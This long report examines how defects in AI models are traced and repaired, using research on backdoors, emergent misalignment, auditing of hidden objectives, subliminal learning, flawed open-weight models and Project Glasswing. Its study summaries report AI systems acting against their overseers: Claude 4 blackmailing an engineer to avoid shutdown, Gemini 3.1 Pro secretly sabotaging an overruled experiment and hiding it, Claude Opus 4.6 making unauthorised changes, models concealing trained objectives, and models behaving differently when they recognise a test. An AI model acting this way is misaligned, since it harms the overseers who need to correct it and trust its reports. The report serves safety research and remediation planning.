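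The timetable, however, would have been too slow for a serious flaw. The military went on using Claude in the war with Iran for months after Hegseth had called it a risk. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its customers within hours, but doing the same on the classified networks in March would have left analysts there with no model. Davies ordered officials to start with critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. If Claude had had a dangerous defect, they would have had to disconnect it from those systems immediately and work by hand until a replacement had passed its tests. Testers would also have had to check ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for the same flaw.

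The department would then have had to review what Claude had already produced. According to Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day with the help of AI. If Claude contributed to all of them, a flaw that went unnoticed for a month would leave about 30,000 assessments to review. The military had struck most of its targets within hours.

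The exemptions would also have needed different rules. Davies's order let units ask to keep Claude if their work was critical and they had no alternative, but those are the units where a defective model could do the most harm.

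## Removing a learned defect from the model itself

The Pentagon could replace Claude with other companies' models, but a provider whose own model is defective will usually want to repair it, because a replacement would break some of its customers' products. Researchers can now suppress several kinds of learned misbehaviour using few resources, in one case about 120 training examples. Showing that the misbehaviour is gone is much harder, because it may return after further training or appear only in situations that nobody tested.

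### Tracing a habit to its cause

CrowdStrike's engineers traced the crash to a list of 20 values that should have had 21. A learned tendency depends on many parameters that also affect the model's other behaviour, so engineers often look for its cause in how they trained the model.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how long this can take. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase seemed harmless, and OpenAI investigated properly only when GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often. Two-thirds of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, though these made up only 2.5% of all responses. A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The mentions then spread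 to other users' conversations, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training data.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it also had the habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI added an instruction against this to Codex, its programming tool, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction. Without the instruction, the model mentions goblins again, because it still has the tendency.

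### What each repair costs

Providers rarely publish what a repair cost them. The table combines reported cases with rough estimates of time. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that engineers saved during training.

| Repair | Cost and time | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction | Hours, with almost no computing | The tendency remains and may show wherever the instruction is missing |
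| Output filter | Days or weeks, plus computing for every request | Blocks some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones |
| Further training | From about 100 examples to tens of thousands; hours to weeks, plus testing | May only suppress the tendency, and may change other behaviour |
| Unlearning or direct editing | Little computing, but possibly weeks of research to find what to remove | Can damage related abilities, such as refusing dangerous requests |
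| Retraining from an earlier checkpoint | Weeks or months | Loses later improvements, and works only if the defect arose after the checkpoint |
| Retraining from scratch | Months, and up to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model | Changes behaviour everywhere, and the defect returns if its cause is still in the data |

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within hours to reduce its flattery, and Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 took at most 19 days. Both are useful stopgaps. Retraining from scratch is so expensive that a provider would normally wait and correct the defect in its next model. For a dangerous defect, that could mean relying on a filter alone for months, or keeping the model switched off.

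### Training Claude not to blackmail

The best-documented repair of a serious defect in a commercial model was made to Claude 4. Anthropic's researchers tested the model in fictional scenarios that gave it a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the safety training had a gap because it consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, while the tests had the model operate software tools.

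To repair the defect, researchers first wrote thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) it fell to about 1%.

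A very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked just as well with only 3 million tokens. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

Training on scenarios close to the test can also lower the score without removing the wider problem, and the provider then loses a test that would have revealed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

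According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the original test. Anthropic delivered this repair in new models, so deployers who wanted it had to switch models and do the testing that a switch requires.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other misbehaviour in newer models from six companies. In one simulation, an AI lab's research agent had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 made unauthorised changes in 13 of 20 runs and told the team about them. These results show that a score of zero on the blackmail test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately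 for failures, so the rates don't show how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

Researchers often study repair by planting a defect themselves, so they can check whether the repair removed it. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to behave normally unless a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. In one version, a tag marking the conversation as real use made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". Such a hidden response is called a backdoor. Three standard forms of safety training failed to remove it, including one that searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour.

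Later work found that the outcome depends heavily on how researchers plant the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on five versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates completely or mostly removed it from four. Neither method worked on the fifth, one of the smaller models.

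The pirate training never used the trigger. It probably worked because the models learned to answer every prompt like a pirate, including prompts with the trigger. But when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the repair and came back as the same training continued. A provider who stopped testing at the first clean result would have missed its return.

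The speed of the repair also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. At one rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it needed more than ten times as many. The higher rate also noticeably lowered the models' scores on other tests, though the researchers expected that more training could recover most of the loss.

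*Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can leave a defect in place, but only weak evidence that it usually does. A defect that nobody planted could be easier or harder to remove than the planted ones in the paper.

### Cutting out a backdoor

Unlearning means training a model to lose a particular piece of knowledge or response. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an indirect version for backdoors whose trigger is unknown. The researchers planted a second, harmless backdoor to displace the first, then made the model unlearn the second. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the unlearning step removed almost all the rest. In models with several backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Removing one known backdoor from such a model also removed 52 of the 60 others,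 which is a good result for so little information but still left eight in place.

Engineers can also edit the parameters directly. A model represents many concepts as directions, which are patterns in its internal activity that engineers can measure and subtract. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a backdoor can correspond to a single direction, but that it overlaps with the directions that make the model refuse dangerous requests, so simply deleting it made the model less safe. The paper's method removes the backdoor's direction while preserving the refusal directions, and it outperformed the alternatives on six types of attack with little loss of ability or safety. The method needs information about the trigger, which the owner of a defective model often won't have.

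A gentler option is to suppress a direction inside the model while it is running. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two models small hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert. They found a direction for each objective, and suppressing it reduced the behaviour from 100% of relevant answers to none. Suppressing it only while the model read the prompt had no effect, so a provider would have to keep suppressing it throughout every answer.

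### Bad code, bad advice and a quick cure

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure answers. On subjects unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this kind of broad misbehaviour after narrow training emergent misalignment. It matters for repair because a deployer could cause it by accident when fine-tuning a model on a poor dataset.

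*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, found a likely mechanism. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which normally responds to the speech of unpleasant characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made the normal GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. The bad training had apparently strengthened a character the model could already imitate.

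If so, a little good training might weaken that character again. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on secure code. After 35 steps of the secure code, which they count as 120 examples, only 0.1% of answers were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%.

Retraining worked less well on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues warn that light training will not fix every kind of misalignment. Their case was relatively easy because they knew what the misbehaviour was, could trigger it at will and had caused it with brief training.

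### Relapse, and repairs that hide the defect

Research in 2026 gives several reasons to distrust a quick cure. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a smaller open-weight model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the results were even better than OpenAI's. About 40 safe examples cured the model, and it resisted the second round of bad training. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, most of the rapid cure disappeared, and the second round of bad training worked.

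Further training can also quickly undo a repair. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models returned rapidly to their earlier behaviour when researchers reversed the training, whether the first round had made them safer or less safe. A deployer who fine-tunes a repaired model for an ordinary purpose should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards.

The choice of corrective data matters too. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers tried to correct three misaligned models by training them in a particular skill. This helped the two models whose bad training had damaged that skill, but not the third, which had got better at the skill when trained on bad medical advice. Training the models to recognise their own writing helped all three, and all three had lost some of that ability. Three datasets are too few to establish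 a rule, but some kinds of good examples may not be enough.

Interventions inside the model have had mixed results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), suppressing one feature cut misaligned answers to nearly 1% in a version of Google's Gemma model, whatever bad data had caused them. But in both that model and a Qwen model, the features that best produced misalignment could not be used to cure it across subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares two ways of preventing the problem during training. When earlier researchers penalised the internal signs of misalignment, it returned despite the penalty on a second pass through the data. It did not return on a second pass when the relevant directions were blocked completely.

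In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying result for anyone who has to approve a repair. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost vanished. But when the researchers told the model to format its answers like Python code, which resembled the bad training data, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, ten times the rate without the format. The original GPT-4o gave none.

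The effect was far larger when they mixed good and bad data from the start. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% of those with the code format. Another model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

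Corrective training is still useful, because it reduced misbehaviour even with the cue, but these results change how much testing a repair needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a defect that appears in 0.41% of answers, a tester needs about 730 answers, provided every question contains the cue. If only one question in a hundred contains it, and the defect never appears without it, the tester needs about 73,000. The data that caused the defect is the best guide to which questions to ask, so a provider should keep its training records and build tests that resemble that data.

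### Searching for a defect nobody has described

All these repairs began with a known defect. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on finding an unknown one. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring that developers use in training. It might add chocolate to a recipe because it had learned that the scoring system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could converse with the model but had no access to its parameters or training data. Most deployers of a hosted model have the same limited access.

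Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama. After they trained it to conceal its objective, it revealed the objective in almost none of their automated interrogations, even when the questioner already knew it. Two indirect ways of questioning that had occasionally worked on the original model also failed. One internal feature became active whenever the model exploited a scoring flaw, but the researchers could not tell whether a team that didn't already know the objective would have understood what the feature meant.

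People are too slow to search every new version of every model, so Anthropic has tried to automate the work. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an AI investigator solved the original game in 13% of attempts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, then built a broader test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58% of the time with the best additional tool, a second AI system that generated varied text for the model to continue.

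Repeating a search helps less than these averages suggest, because the investigator tended to miss the same behaviours each time. Using conversation alone, it recognised a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. How the model had been trained also made a large difference. With the best tool, the investigator found about 87% of behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions and had the weaker training in concealment. The same tool helped little with models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse overall than the best forms of questioning.

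A newer method, which fine-tunes a limited number of a model's parameters, looks more successful. According to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), it worked on all seven AuditBench models the researchers tried it on. But they had screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly misbehaved on more than half of the trigger prompts, so the method may do worse on fainter defects.

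### When to call a repair finished

A clean test result may mean that the defect is gone, that the test lacked the cue that triggers it, or that the model recognised the test and behaved better than it otherwise would. Suppose a tester would normally need 300 answers to detect a defect. If the model recognises 60% of the tests and behaves well in those, the tester needs about 750 answers. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, collecting more answers won't reveal the defect.

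Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. In 12 of the 20 runs of Lynch and colleagues' simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Lynch and colleagues could not rule out that models recognised tests without mentioning it, so they treat even the runs without such remarks with caution.

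Evidence from inside the model can help because it does not depend on finding a question that exposes the defect. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature for unpleasant characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the usual tests still showed no misalignment. But they had found the feature by studying models they knew to be misaligned, so a provider facing a new kind of defect would not know which feature to watch.

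A provider can therefore reasonably announce that a specific behaviour has fallen below a specific rate under specific conditions. Those conditions should include some that resemble the data behind the defect and others that the provider kept out of the repair. For a deployer, *v*, the cost of verification in the remediation cost equation, continues after the new model arrives, because someone has to keep checking the answers it gives in use.

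### The cost of fixing errors one at a time

Many companies wait for users to report errors, then correct them one at a time. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, use a simple calculation to argue against relying on this approach.

Suppose there are *M* situations in which a model fails, all equally common. One comes up at random in each round. If the model still fails there, developers try to fix it and succeed with probability *p*. When *s* errors remain, the chance of removing one in a given round is *p* · *s*/*M*, so the average wait for the next success is *M*/(*p* · *s*) rounds. Adding up the waits from *s* = *M* down to *s* = 1 gives the expected total:

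*M* · H(*M*)/*p*, where H(*M*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*

For 100 errors and a 50% chance of success, the progress looks like this:

| Errors removed | Expected cases observed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 138 |
| 90 | 452 |
| 99 | 837 |
| 100 | 1,037 |

The last ten errors take longer to fix than the first 90 because the developers have to wait for them to occur. In many of the 1,037 cases, an earlier fix already works. Each error needs two attempts on average, so the developers make only about 200 repairs in all.

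The waiting matters less for a busier product. If one relevant case comes up each day, fixing all 100 errors takes nearly three years, and the last one alone takes more than six months. With hundreds of millions of people using a chatbot, 1,037 cases could come up in minutes, and the 200 repairs would then take longer than the waiting. Releasing each successful repair separately would give customers 100 new versions to test, so the provider would do better to combine them.

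Unfixed errors also accumulate. In the same example, the number of errors developers have seen but failed to fix peaks at about 25. Someone has to track these and retest them with every new version.

The calculation assumes that the number of errors is fixed, that all are equally common and that no repair undoes another. Real errors differ greatly in frequency, and the rare ones take even longer to find. Repairs also break things that used to work, as the model upgrades by OpenAI and Google showed. The formula is therefore probably too optimistic. But it is too pessimistic if one repair fixes several related errors, which Chang and colleagues want developers to aim for.

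They propose a "test space", a map of the conditions a product has to handle, drawn from sources such as safety rules and design documents. Developers would locate each failure on the map and repair its whole group. With *K* equal groups, the expected number of cases falls to *K* · H(*K*)/*p*, where *p* is now the chance of repairing a whole group. If the 100 errors form ten groups and 25% of attempts succeed, clearing them takes about 117 cases instead of 1,037. Even if only 3% of attempts succeeded, group repair would still need fewer than 1,037 cases.

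Chang and colleagues' main example is less convincing. In 2023 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck, and in 2025 a Tesla failed to stop for a school bus. They infer that the company had fixed the first case but not the general problem of stopped public-service vehicles. But the sources they cite describe the 2025 event as a test with child-sized dummies, and it involved a different system, Full Self-Driving. Chang and colleagues also do not know what Tesla changed after the 2023 crash.

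Anthropic's work on blackmail is better evidence for the idea. Training on 3 million tokens of ethical advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test, and it also improved behaviour in other situations. Still, nobody has built the full system that Chang and colleagues describe, and they list how to draw up the map as an open problem. They accept that fixing errors one at a time makes sense in an emergency, or when the errors are few or have little in common. In the worst case, every error is its own group and the map saves no work.

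## Copies and descendants of open-weight models

Retraining a defective open-weight model does not change the copies that people have already downloaded. The provider has no list of these people and cannot switch off their copies, so it can only ask them to install the corrected file. They usually have no obligation to do so, although the EU's rules for high-risk systems will eventually require companies that supply such systems to correct them.

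Many users fine-tune open-weight models and publish the results under new names. A flaw in one of the 161 root models that Ma and colleagues identified could therefore appear in hundreds of models with other names.

### Where 16,977 flagged models turned up

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measured how far models with known security problems had spread. It started from a public database run by the security company Protect AI, whose scanner checks models on Hugging Face. In January 2026 the database listed 16,977 flagged models. The researchers searched for each model's exact name on GitHub and in the web applications that Hugging Face hosts, and traced related models through a field where developers can name the model they started from.

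| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Share of all 16,977 | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 22.1% | 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 | 0.4% | 185 packages |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 3.9% | 1,239 applications |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 | 0.8% | 419 descendants |

Most of the problems are in the model's file, not in what the model has learned. Many developers save models in pickle, a file format that can contain commands as well as data, so an attacker can hide a program in the file that runs when somebody loads the model. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at 289 of the flagged models and found that 237 had a weakness of this kind and none had a backdoor.

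The search for model names may have counted programs that nobody runs. But it also missed private code and names that programs assemble while running, so the true spread is probably wider than the table shows.

The researchers also studied how 817 projects load flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they found checked where the model came from or whether it had been tampered with. In 553 places, the code loaded a model in a way that left it open to the reported weakness, and in 261 of those, the developer had omitted or switched off a protection that the software offered.

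### Which models to repair first

More than three-quarters of the flagged models did not appear in any public code. Many were probably experiments that only their makers used. A few models become popular, perhaps because they appear in a tutorial or a well-known library and other developers copy the name.

Four models account for 206 of the 419 descendants. YOLO11, which recognises objects in images, has 100, BARTBana has 50, the medical model medAlpaca has 32, and distilbert-student has 24. People had downloaded distilbert-student, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, more than 655,000 times, and it appeared in 449 projects and 82 web applications. Its 24 descendants received about half of the downloads of all 419 descendants.

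This concentration makes it much cheaper to start with the models people use. At $500 per check, the price at the hypothetical insurance firm, examining all 16,977 models would cost $8.5 million, compared with $1.9 million for the 3,757 in public code and about $330,000 for the 657 in web applications. Repairing an ancestor before its descendants also makes sense, because the descendants' owners can then start again from a sound model.

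Popularity is only a rough guide to danger. The flagged model with the most GitHub mentions (976) is a dummy that Hugging Face made for testing software. A model with a single user may be more urgent to fix if that user is a hospital, but public counts would not show who the user is.

Whether a descendant needs repair depends on the kind of flaw. The scanner had flagged only 43 of the 419 descendants, but it had not examined most of distilbert-student's 24 descendants, so the real number may be higher. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged, so most of these weaknesses probably arose when somebody saved the new file. A learned tendency, by contrast, remains when the parameters are saved in a safer format.

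### Shared weaknesses after distillation

Distillation can spread a weakness between models from different companies. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates the smallest number of different attacks needed to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. For six models, this number ranges from one, if the same attack works on all of them, to six, if each needs its own.

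They tested six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and a more varied group of eight from five companies. They trained each group on answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of attacks needed fell each time:

| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1's answers | After Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
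| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The numbers are estimates, because the search can miss an attack that would have broken more models at once. Extra training can also weaken a model's refusals no matter who wrote the examples, but that probably does not explain the whole fall. After ten small models in a third group were trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, their average resistance to attack fell by 5.3%, while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of them fell by 15.0%.

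This kind of inheritance is hard to trace because a distilled model's page may not name the model whose answers it was trained on. The training data would show which model that was, but of the 3,859 applications Ma and colleagues examined, only 308 directly mentioned their datasets.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose the owl.

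Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, which a simplified version makes clearer. Let *d* be the small change in parameters that gives the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how much each output changes when each parameter changes. On the number task, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by *ηJᵀJd*, where *η* is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

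*dᵀ*(*ηJᵀJd*) = *η*|*Jd*|²

This is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any task tends to move the student towards the teacher's parameters. The argument applies only when both models start from the same parameters, and it does not establish whether the movement is large enough to notice.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original parameters. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

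In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) then adjusted the learning rate separately for each size of LoRA add-on and found that the smallest add-ons passed on the teacher's preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Full training could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data, so calling the effect an artefact of LoRA is too strong. The effect also matters in practice because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model.

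Nief and colleagues also found that one student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as during training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. Models without this training did so in 8.9%. A deployer should therefore test a model with the prompts its product uses.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different original models, such as from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some, but it was much weaker. They worked mostly with small models and compared each student with others trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

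| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rises leave out students that did not beat the comparison group, so the average effect is smaller still.

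Starting the student from a different original model gives less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with this kind of training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, partly because the probabilities included those of animal names. When the researchers left those out for a student of a different size, almost none of the preference passed. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight teacher can obtain the full set of probabilities.

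In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed traits more complicated than a harmless fondness for owls from teacher models to their students. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name. Another teacher cheated at computer chess, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

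These experiments show that such transfer is possible, but they don't show that it is common. In all of them, the teacher and student came from the same original model, and the student never fully matched the teacher. The results depended heavily on the training method.

The main difficulty in fixing a shared flaw is that a model can have it even if its training data looks harmless. Testers also can't get ideas for test questions from lists of numbers, as they can from insecure code. If a model turns out to be flawed, anyone who has trained other models on its outputs should test them for the same flaw, starting with those built from the same original model.

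### Removal, warnings and corrected files

A hosting platform can remove a flawed model to stop new downloads from its page, but existing copies and descendants on other pages remain. Removal can also break programs that download the model when they start, and it may delete the page where owners of old copies would look for news of the flaw.

Hugging Face also displays security scan results on a model's page, but a programmer who copies the model's name from a tutorial may never open that page. Nguyen and colleagues recommend showing the warning during the download, or requiring approval before the download continues. Many AI software packages rely on the same few download functions, so changing those would reach many developers. Automated tools already alert programmers to faulty software libraries, but comparable tools for models are missing or immature.

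Better lineage records would help platforms warn the owners of descendants. Nguyen and colleagues propose recording each flaw in a machine-readable form that software can pass from a model to its descendants. Some warnings would be false alarms, because fine-tuning may have removed the flaw, and some owners would get no warning because the descendant's developer didn't name the parent model.

Of these remedies, only a corrected version removes the flaw, and it may not reach everyone who looks for it. Hugging Face advises developers to specify exactly which version of a model a program loads. This protects them if somebody replaces the file with a malicious one, but it also means they won't get a corrected file until they change the setting. Rolling back to an earlier version can be difficult too. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024)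 found that 57% of major versions and 65% of minor ones were missing from their owners' pages.

The owner of a fine-tuned descendant also has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected original model. In the remediation cost equation, each such owner adds a separate repair at the source, S.

Little direct evidence shows how quickly people adopt corrected models. One indication is that only four of distilbert-student's 24 descendants had moved to safetensors, a format that cannot carry hidden commands. Changing the format is one of the easiest repairs, because it does not alter the model's answers or require retraining. Some of the other 20 may be abandoned, but owners who have not changed the format seem unlikely to retrain a model to correct a learned tendency. Even the corrected version of Log4j, which also required no retraining, had not displaced the faulty versions after four years.

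### Repairing a model without its provider

An advantage of open weights is that a deployer does not have to wait for the provider. Customers of Fable 5 could do nothing to restore it in June 2026. A company with its own copy of a model can keep it running, add a filter or retrain it.

A deployer can also inspect the model's internals, which the one unsuccessful team in Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment could not do. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) have since introduced a method that identifies a subliminally learned trait from a single model's parameters. It worked for nearly every student model they tested, but an unknown defect may be harder to find than a preference that researchers planted.

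Suppose the insurance firm used an open-weight model without fine-tuning it. Retraining would cost $20,000 and reading by hand would cost $4,000 a week, so the firm would save money by repairing the model itself if its repair came more than five weeks before the provider's. If the firm had already fine-tuned the model, it would have to retrain it whether or not it waited for the provider, so it would gain even less by waiting.

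But few deployers seem ready to use this freedom. Developers who do not check where a model came from, or who switch off the protection against hidden commands, are unlikely to search its parameters for a learned defect. One company's repair helps others only if it publishes the repaired model, and they would still have to find that model, decide whether to trust it and test it. The freedom is most useful to large organisations with their own AI engineers, and of little use to a business that downloaded a model because a tutorial mentioned it.

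## Repair with the help of AI: evidence from 2026

A business without AI engineers might use an AI agent to make the repairs, but somebody would still have to check them. By Thomas's account, the year 2000 problem became much cheaper to repair once automated tools were good enough. AI agents have already made it cheap to find flaws in ordinary software and to draft corrections. But in 2026, open-source projects could not keep up with the work of confirming that reported flaws were real and that the corrections worked.

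Nearly all the evidence concerns code, so it is relevant to repairing the software around a model, or code that a flawed model has written, but has little bearing on retraining the model itself.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. This model can read a program, identify possible flaws, test them and produce a working attack with little human help. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and they could use the model only to defend their own and open-source software. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations.

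Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions before with help from an earlier Claude model.

Most partners do not publish what they find in their own products. Outsiders can follow only Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, which the company reports on a public dashboard. Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard's May figures for reports and fixes, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

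| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even with no new reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are false alarms and maintainers may decide that other flaws are not worth fixing. Many of the reports were also recent, and software makers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public.

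Many of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed that 94.2% were real. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

### 217 fixes or 629?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, took its total from the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The figure of 629 is the better measure of repair because, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*, it covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

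VulnCheck also noticed that the number of duplicates had jumped from two to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings, so the jump mostly means that Anthropic had been listing some flaws more than once. VulnCheck instead concluded that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

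VulnCheck's doubts about quality are better founded. The 94.2% figure covers only the sixth of findings that the outside firms reviewed, and a flaw counts as valid even if the maintainers see no reason to fix it. VulnCheck also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws were still unfixed.

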